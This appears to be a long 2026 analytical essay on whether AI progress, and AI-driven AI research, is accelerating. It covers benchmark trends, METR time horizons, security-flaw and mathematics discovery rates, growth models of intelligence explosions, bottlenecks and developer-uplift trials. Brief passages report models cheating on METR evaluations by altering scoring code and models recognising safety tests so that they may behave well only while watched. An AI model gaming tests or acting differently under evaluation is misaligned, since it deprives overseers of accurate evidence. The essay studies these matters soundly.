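The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a separate series of cyber-security tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's newest results were above the earlier trend. Among these series, this is the clearest sign of a further rise in 2026, but it covers only one field, in which AI companies have invested heavily.

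### A step or a steeper slope

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. In his review of early 2026, Todd wrote that outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, but that on Anthropic's own index it seemed to bring six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that the indexes differed because Anthropic's contains more long coding tasks, at which Mythos was particularly good, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to mathematics at the top. He thought the jump was most likely due to chance or an unusually large training run, and that a single model could hardly change the estimated trend.

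A one-off jump looks like a faster trend until enough time has passed. Suppose an index that rises 14 points a year also jumps 5 points once. Measured from just before the jump, it gains 12 points in the first six months, which looks like 24 points a year. Over two years it gains 33 points, or 16.5 a year, so the jump adds only 2.5 points a year to the average.

Todd proposed watching Mythos's horizon at 80 per cent success, which he expected to be about six hours. METR's chart, as Naam describes it, shows four hours, still two doublings above Opus 4.6. Todd also wanted to see whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. Astra stayed close to the earlier pace, and Fable 5.2 exceeded it. These results fit a jump at Mythos better than a lasting doubling of the pace, but they don't rule out a moderate acceleration.

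Sceptics read the public record similarly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argues that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included. With them, Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up can improve faster than before even if the best model in the world does not.

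### When tests run out

A benchmark loses precision as models approach a perfect score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the slope of 0.21 that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI. Going from 50 correct answers to 52 then corresponds to a gain of 0.4 index points, while going from 96 to 98 corresponds to 3.4 points, or about three months of progress at 14 points a year. Near the top, two lucky answers or two faulty questions can therefore look like a surge. Once models score 100 per cent, the test can't measure further progress, so even an index that combines many tests needs a constant supply of harder ones.

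Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn of contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers instead of working them out, so its score rises faster than its ability. They recommend secret test sets and fresh questions every month. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, which the human researchers then checked and revised.)

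Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. A model that can run programs may find the expected answer on the machine or alter the code that scores it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that some of the strongest models of 2026 undermined METR's test by cheating, while others exceeded its range. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 eight-hour tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the cheats count as successes, 45 per cent if they count as failures and 53 per cent if the tester leaves them out. With a steepness of 0.6 in METR's formula, the model's time horizon is 12.8, 6.3 or 9.2 hours respectively. The tester's treatment of cheating can therefore double or halve the measured time horizon.

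Models are also getting better at recognising tests of their behaviour. METR's *Notes* describes an experiment by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake or like a trap. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. This makes fast progress more dangerous, because developers learn less from the safety tests they have time to run.

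### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*. Exponential growth means a steady doubling time, so this finding alone is not evidence of a further speed-up. The models also designed tests that METR's staff found useless, and they scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that the models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

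The three series in which Epoch AI found a break are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Abilities that take longer to check, such as choosing a research direction, may not have sped up as much. METR's new tasks show that models are still weak at some kinds of judgement, but one round of results can't show how fast they are improving.

Even a passed check can overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* also describes a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. If that share stays constant as new models are released, the benchmark overstates useful ability but not how fast it is growing. If the share rises, the benchmark also exaggerates progress.

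Companies' records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, which would affect the success rates even if the agents stayed the same.

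These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's horizon. If tasks in the two ranges take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 per cent estimate is less certain because it extends the curve to much shorter tasks than those in OpenAI's two groups.

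Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous or impossible tasks, also found an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes there, and one of nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into task lengths were 33 and 41 times higher. Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon work reliably without supervision, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is improving fast, since the 50 per cent horizon in the rough calculation grew almost as quickly as METR's.

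### Have discoveries sped up?

Real discoveries, unlike benchmarks, have no maximum score. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in public records of cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, taking January 2026 as the likely date of any change. They found a sharp acceleration in cyber security, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear change in algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

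The number of publicly listed security flaws grew enormously, as the study's counts for four software makers show:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones, so part of the rise may reflect more trivial flaws. But in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, flaws above the lowest level of severity rose from 2 to 14, so trivial flaws do not explain the increase there. Discoveries may also have risen because people are searching harder, with or without AI, for fear that attackers will find the flaws first. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose 10 per cent from the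 previous six months, while the number of newly listed flaws rose 45 per cent. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

A possible cryptographic breakthrough followed in early December. American security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography, and leading technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called it a big deal but was waiting for the situation to become clearer. Until the details are public, the possible breakthrough can't count as evidence of faster AI discovery.

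In mathematics, the amount of work has grown faster than anyone can judge its value. Researchers posted 743 new papers in combinatorics to the main online archive in July 2026, compared with 377 in January. Solutions to famous open problems are a better measure of importance, but there are few of them. Mathematicians solved 13 of Ben Green's 100 open problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months after his December 2025 list, researchers reported solving two more and half of a third. AI was involved in one of the two full solutions and in the half. Counting the half as a whole gives three solutions, compared with about 1.2 expected at the earlier pace. At that pace, three or more would occur by chance about one time in eight.

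The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November is a far greater achievement than most entries on such lists. According to his *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof indicates how much the best systems can do but is weak evidence about the pace of discovery, because the hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of those in the previous 26 years.

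Algorithms are the area closest to AI research, and their publicly recorded rate of improvement has hardly changed. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI contributed five improvements, but they account for a fairly small share of the total gain. An AI system also cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23 per cent, which is not exceptional in that contest's history.

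Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because in January even a simple AI system had set records on several optimisation problems for very little money. Less spending on such problems could explain it, or AI may be worse at them than at finding security flaws. Companies also have good reason to keep better training methods secret, so the discoveries that would speed up AI most are the least likely to appear in public data.

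## What would a causal explanation of acceleration have to contain?

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A causal explanation of that change has to include what raised the rate, by how much, and what the rate would have been otherwise. Many explanations only list things that grew, such as chips, staff, spending and the amount of code that AI writes, most of which were already growing before 2024.

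### From a trend to a cause

A causal explanation needs a defined outcome, such as the yearly gain in the best ECI score before and after a given date. It also needs a list of candidate drivers, including ones the analyst doesn't favour. For the 2024 break, the candidates include more training compute, more researchers, better data, the arrival of reasoning models, and help from AI in research. They also include rivalry, which acts indirectly by making companies spend more or release sooner.

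Timing can weaken the case for a proposed cause. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its software-engineering agent, in February 2025, ten months after the break. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Claude had until then written only a low single-digit percentage of the company's published code. AI's help with research is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 2024 speed-up, though it could explain a later one.

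Each remaining driver needs a mechanism, a series of steps that lead from it to the outcome. With AI help, engineers might finish their code sooner, run more experiments, find more improvements and so train a better model. But if finished code has to wait weeks for available chips, engineers can't run more experiments, and the amount of AI-written code could rise tenfold without making the next model any better.

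The counterfactual is the rate of progress without the driver, which analysts estimate from an earlier period, a similar company or a mathematical model. The meaning of a claim like "AI caused most of the acceleration" depends on it. Suppose AI help and extra compute each multiply the pace of progress by 1.5, together raising it from 1 to 2.25. Without AI help the pace would be 1.5, so AI accounts for 0.75 of the 1.25 gain, or 60 per cent. By the same reasoning compute also accounts for 60 per cent, and the shares add up to 120 per cent. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. That figure alone does not imply that removing every other driver would have reduced the gain by only 20 per cent.

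A common cause can make two things rise together even if neither affects the other. A company with more money buys more chips, and it also uses more AI in its research. Even if the chips produce all the progress, AI use will rise along with that progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar objection from sceptics, who observed that Anthropic's gains in capability seemed to come from spending on compute that was growing even faster.

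An experiment would separate the two most convincingly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute. Since that would be expensive, the paper also proposes asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would be cheap, but it would only measure what managers believe.

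A causal claim also predicts what happens when someone removes the cause. If AI help raised the pace, a company that switched off its research agents for three months would find fewer improvements in that time, and its later models would gain less, though its existing models would stay as good as before. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 doesn't isolate this effect, because the company stopped both training its most capable models and letting them use tools. Either change could have caused a slowdown afterwards.

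### Why a growing input is not enough

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^k

Here A is the level of the software, meaning how much research or other useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and R is the research input. The exponent k is the return to adding more research at the same time, which is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If b were 0, a constant research effort would improve the software by the same percentage every year, but with any larger b that percentage shrinks over time.

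Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of progress:

growth rate of A = R^k / A^b

Research raises this rate, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. Suppose k is 0.6, b is 0.75 and research input doubles every 12 months. R^k then grows by 52 per cent a year. The rate of progress stays constant if A^b grows equally fast, which happens when the software doubles every 15 months. If the software improved faster than that, A^b would outgrow R^k and progress would slow down, while if it improved more slowly, progress would speed up. In the long run, each doubling of research input therefore brings k/b doublings of software, or 0.8 here.

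After five years of this, research input is 32 times as large, but the software still doubles every 15 months, so its progress has not accelerated. For the software to double every 7.5 months, research input would have to double every six months instead of every twelve, or the ratio k/b would have to rise from 0.8 to 1.6. An input explains acceleration only if its own growth sped up or its effect became stronger.

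This is a problem for the simplest explanation of the 2024 break, which is growth in training compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the training compute of notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so continued growth at that rate would not have changed the pace of progress. The same increase in compute may have begun to produce larger gains in capability, since reasoning models gave developers a new way to use it. Compute may also have grown faster, but public data on training compute since 2024 are too scarce to tell.

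A sudden increase in research input speeds up software progress only temporarily. If research input doubles overnight, the pace rises by 52 per cent at once, then gradually returns to where it was because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A coding agent that doubled researchers' output but never improved would have this effect. For the acceleration to last, AI has to make research input grow faster year after year.

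### When AI does the research

Better AI can do that if it carries out the research itself. Suppose AI does all the work on a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × A^k = A^(1−b+k)

growth rate of A = A^(k−b)

When A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(k−b). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the last.

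With k = 0.6 and b = 0.5, that factor is about 0.93, so progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes six months, the first ten take 45 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace, and the eleventh takes three. With b = 0.75, the factor is about 1.11, so progress slows down. The first ten doublings then take 100 months, and the eleventh takes 17.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it can continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. In their model, this happens when the ratio k/b is above 1. The ratio is 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. But the ratio doesn't determine how quickly the pace changes. In the first example, the software has to improve about a thousandfold before the pace of progress doubles, so a self-sustaining acceleration can still take years to produce anything like an explosion.

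The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if A measures only efficiency, the result is really a labour explosion, in which the number of automated researchers soars but their intelligence stays the same. The paper presents the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

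### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate the ratio from history. It analyzes what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the amount of hardware then stopped growing.

Its example is a set of AI systems that each write one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, which one system writes in two months. The same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing, even though more and more systems are at work. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. An infinite series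 of such doublings would take eight months in total. The break-even point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

To judge which side of that line real software falls on, Forethought compares how often efficiency doubled with how often total research effort doubled. It cites estimates of about 1.4 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research in image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out new capabilities, as well as improvements developers make after the main training run. Forethought adjusts for both and estimates roughly 1 to 4 doublings per doubling of research.

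It then lowers this estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because of a possible common cause, the steady growth in computing power available for experiments over the period of the data. If the additional chips led to many of the discoveries, the historical figures overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. The lower range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, so the disagreement is about how much past software progress depended on growing compute.

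AI progress could be dangerous even if it slows down after full automation. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and the return is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling would take 37 per cent less time than the last, so the second would take 19 days and the third 12.

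### Loops and their strength

AI has not taken over all of AI research, so a model of the present has to describe how AI assists researchers. Cunningham and colleagues do this with a directed graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their basic version, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find new algorithms that raise efficiency again. A second, shorter loop represents how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder.

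Each arrow has an elasticity. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent, the strength of the loop is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop, and an elasticity of zero breaks it. When several loops run from efficiency back to new discoveries, their strengths add up. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. The growth model above is a special case in which the direct loop has a strength of 1 − b and the loop through AI labour has a strength of k, so the total is above 1 when k is larger than b.

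To compare the loop with real data, the researchers rewrite the condition as three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research seem to have roughly tripled every year. They set the last factor at 6.5, which means that tripling effective compute, whether through chips or algorithms, adds about seven points to the ECI. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. It would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made its research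 15 per cent more productive.

A rough check suggests that the loop was weaker than that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. The researchers also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining.

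However, the average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If all of the gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to bring larger gains than earlier ones, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates that the researchers list differ widely. Some cover only the main training run, others the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple every year and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold changes as follows:

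| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs now grow fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. Published figures for these two growth rates would help answer the question more than another survey of engineers' self-reported productivity.

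### Narrow progress and short spurts

The loop needs only the capabilities that help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow, unlike the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They think acceleration in narrow capabilities, such as optimising code and training methods, is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Narrow acceleration could still spread. For example, AI used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

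The economy may therefore be the wrong place to look for evidence against an intelligence explosion. But anyone who expects an explosion because AI has become much better at improving code has to explain how that gain would spread to broad capabilities. The dispute is over how strongly better algorithms raise those capabilities, and whether the effect weakens as the algorithms improve.

A loop can also speed up progress for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that procedure's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Any further progress would have to come from the other procedure. Some parts of the work also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity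 can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and a year of faster progress could be one.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Both the growth model and Forethought's example treat enough copies of a weak AI as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

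His own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI does on them per unit of compute. All the tasks are necessary to some degree, so a large surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Under these conditions, an explosion on fixed hardware requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

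If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can substitute for each other, output can rise only about sixfold. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, output could only double. If only capability improves, AI must spread the same chips over more tasks, leaving less compute for each.

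Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which makes the efficiency return 1.07, just above the break-even point of 1. He puts the capability return at 3.45, based on METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He counts only the 46 per cent of that growth that a separate study attributes to software. He also infers from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people.

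That last inference is bold, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real research. But the capability return would stay above 1 unless the time horizon grew less than a third as fast as Tadepalli assumes, with a doubling time of about 15 months or more.

The efficiency return has almost none. Three of the four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which excludes algorithms that improve efficiency only at larger scale, is 9 per cent a year. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, in 49 per cent of cases both returns were above 1. He warns that this figure is the share of assumptions that lead to an explosion, not the probability of one. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

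The model also predicts that, at the central estimates, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but lowering the capability return by the same amount would not, because capability does not limit the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have in recent years. Tadepalli's result looks more alarming, but both results could be right, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and become strong enough later. His model leaves out compute for experiments, which many sceptics consider the most important limit.

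### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gives the most pessimistic of these estimates, drawing on the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. But by Cunningham and colleagues' own numbers, 9 per cent against a threshold of 15, it falls short by a factor of less than two.

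The gap between the two estimates is easier to judge in terms of research output. If the other two factors keep their values, each ECI point adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort in a loop that is five to ten times too weak. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, that would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. A low return to research would have the same effect. If the other two factors are right, the disagreement is about whether engineers who report a fourfold gain really produce four times as much research, which has to be measured. A 1.5-fold gain would not be surprising if code were only one part of the work.

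Naam also argues that progress gets harder at every step and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. This fits the growth model, in which constant research effort produces slower and slower progress. If AI's growing contribution offsets that slowdown, it can be an important driver of AI progress without accelerating it.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a later essay by Naam, examines systems in which many AI agents work in parallel. He found that more agents solve many problems faster but add little on harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. In the growth model, this is a claim about k. If k were 0.3 instead of 0.6 and b were 0.5, each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the last, and the loop that sped up in the earlier example would slow down.

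An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour declined much less. But the experiment shows only the limits of running one generation of agents for longer. A better model might find ideas that no number of its predecessors would have found, which is why Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

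### Bottlenecks

Of the possible bottlenecks, researchers disagree most about compute for experiments. Suppose AI labour and experiments contribute equally to research input in the growth model, so that doubling labour alone raises that input by only 41 per cent. With k = 0.6 and b = 0.5, growth would then slow down, because each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, rather than 7 per cent less time as it would without a limit on experiments.

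Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, they could run far more experiments on a fixed set of chips. They can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If the number of useful experiments grew in proportion to A, research input would too, and the loop would speed up again.

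The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. Some improvements pay off only at large scale, and companies may have to test them at that scale. The outcome depends on how well additional research labour can replace experiments. Published estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the main attempt to measure it inconclusive.

Data could limit the loop even with enough chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares training in artificial environments, where AI can practise at enormous speed, to how the program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. Most work outside fields such as mathematics and programming can't be practised this way, and AI would probably need new methods to learn more from each example. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress was really better data,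 while others argue that it mostly let models learn more from the data they had. If the first group is right, automated researchers will soon run short of training data in fields where nobody can check the answers quickly.

Some tasks are hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But lists of such tasks go out of date. Designing algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it. People can also move to whatever work remains, so a few leftover tasks slow the loop less than their number suggests.

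Each new generation of AI also needs time to train. Forethought expects developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. But training runs can't keep getting shorter forever. If none could take less than two weeks, there would be at most 26 generations a year, however capable the automated researchers became.

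### Slower loops through revenue and hardware

Chips and electricity limit a software loop only if it needs more and more compute. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Such cancellations would slow AI progress without stopping it if software could sustain its own acceleration. Otherwise, acceleration would depend on revenue from AI paying for its chips.

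80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how that might happen. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of an office worker could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would spend the money on more chips to run more AI workers and train better models, which would earn still more. AI workers could also help design and build chips. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research spending on hardware has historically halved the price of computing about five to seven times, though it thinks these figures may be somewhat too high. Its estimate of the return on software research is lower.

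Two loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. With k = 0.6 and b = 0.75, each doubling in the software loop took 11 per cent longer than the last. Suppose each doubling also brought in enough money to buy 41 per cent more compute for research. Research input would then grow almost threefold with each doubling of the software, and each doubling would take about 10 per cent less time than the last.

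The hardware loop depends mainly on how much additional compute a gain in capability pays for. This is hard to estimate because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, AI companies' budgets have come largely from investors rather than revenue. Investors' expectations therefore partly drive the loop.

The loops also differ in how long they take. A ban on using AI for AI research would slow the software loop within months. Much of the slowdown from a collapse in investment would come years later, when the unbuilt data centres would have opened.

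## How can AI's own contribution to AI research be measured?

Whether AI research can speed itself up depends largely on how much more research people get done with better AI. Uplift is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate it from Anthropic engineers' self-reports. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody does the same work twice, once with AI and once without. A randomised trial comes closest, because researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI. In a survey, people have to imagine working without it. Counts of AI-written code and ratings of AI's role include no such comparison, so they are the weakest evidence that AI has made research faster.

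Uplift also differs between kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, while engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. At the time of the workshop, in July 2025, AI seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding. Most attempts to measure uplift also focus on coding, so they provide little evidence of how much AI helps people choose the right experiment.

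### Trials with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before the coin flip.

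Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

Random assignment makes it likely that AI caused the slowdown, but only for developers like these, who knew their code very well and worked to strict quality standards. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before. Models have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure is out of date. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup the developers believed they had and the slowdown the researchers measured still matters, because many later estimates of uplift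 rely on such beliefs.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new recruits 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, and that its trial missed much of the gain.

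The trial had become hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers also worked on other things while their AI agents were busy, which made the time per task hard to record.

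A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI shortens six of them by 10 per cent and four by 75 per cent. AI then saves 36 per cent of the total time, but the measured saving is only 10 per cent if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial.

An outside analysis of the data weakly supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent for the whole sample and 12 per cent for tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who benefited most was about 25 per cent faster. These gains are far smaller than the doublings people report in surveys, but nobody can calculate from this data how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.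 METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits newer models with "material acceleration" but calls the trial method "now unreliable".

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same prepared tasks would avoid the selection problem but make the work less realistic.

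### Asking the people who use AI

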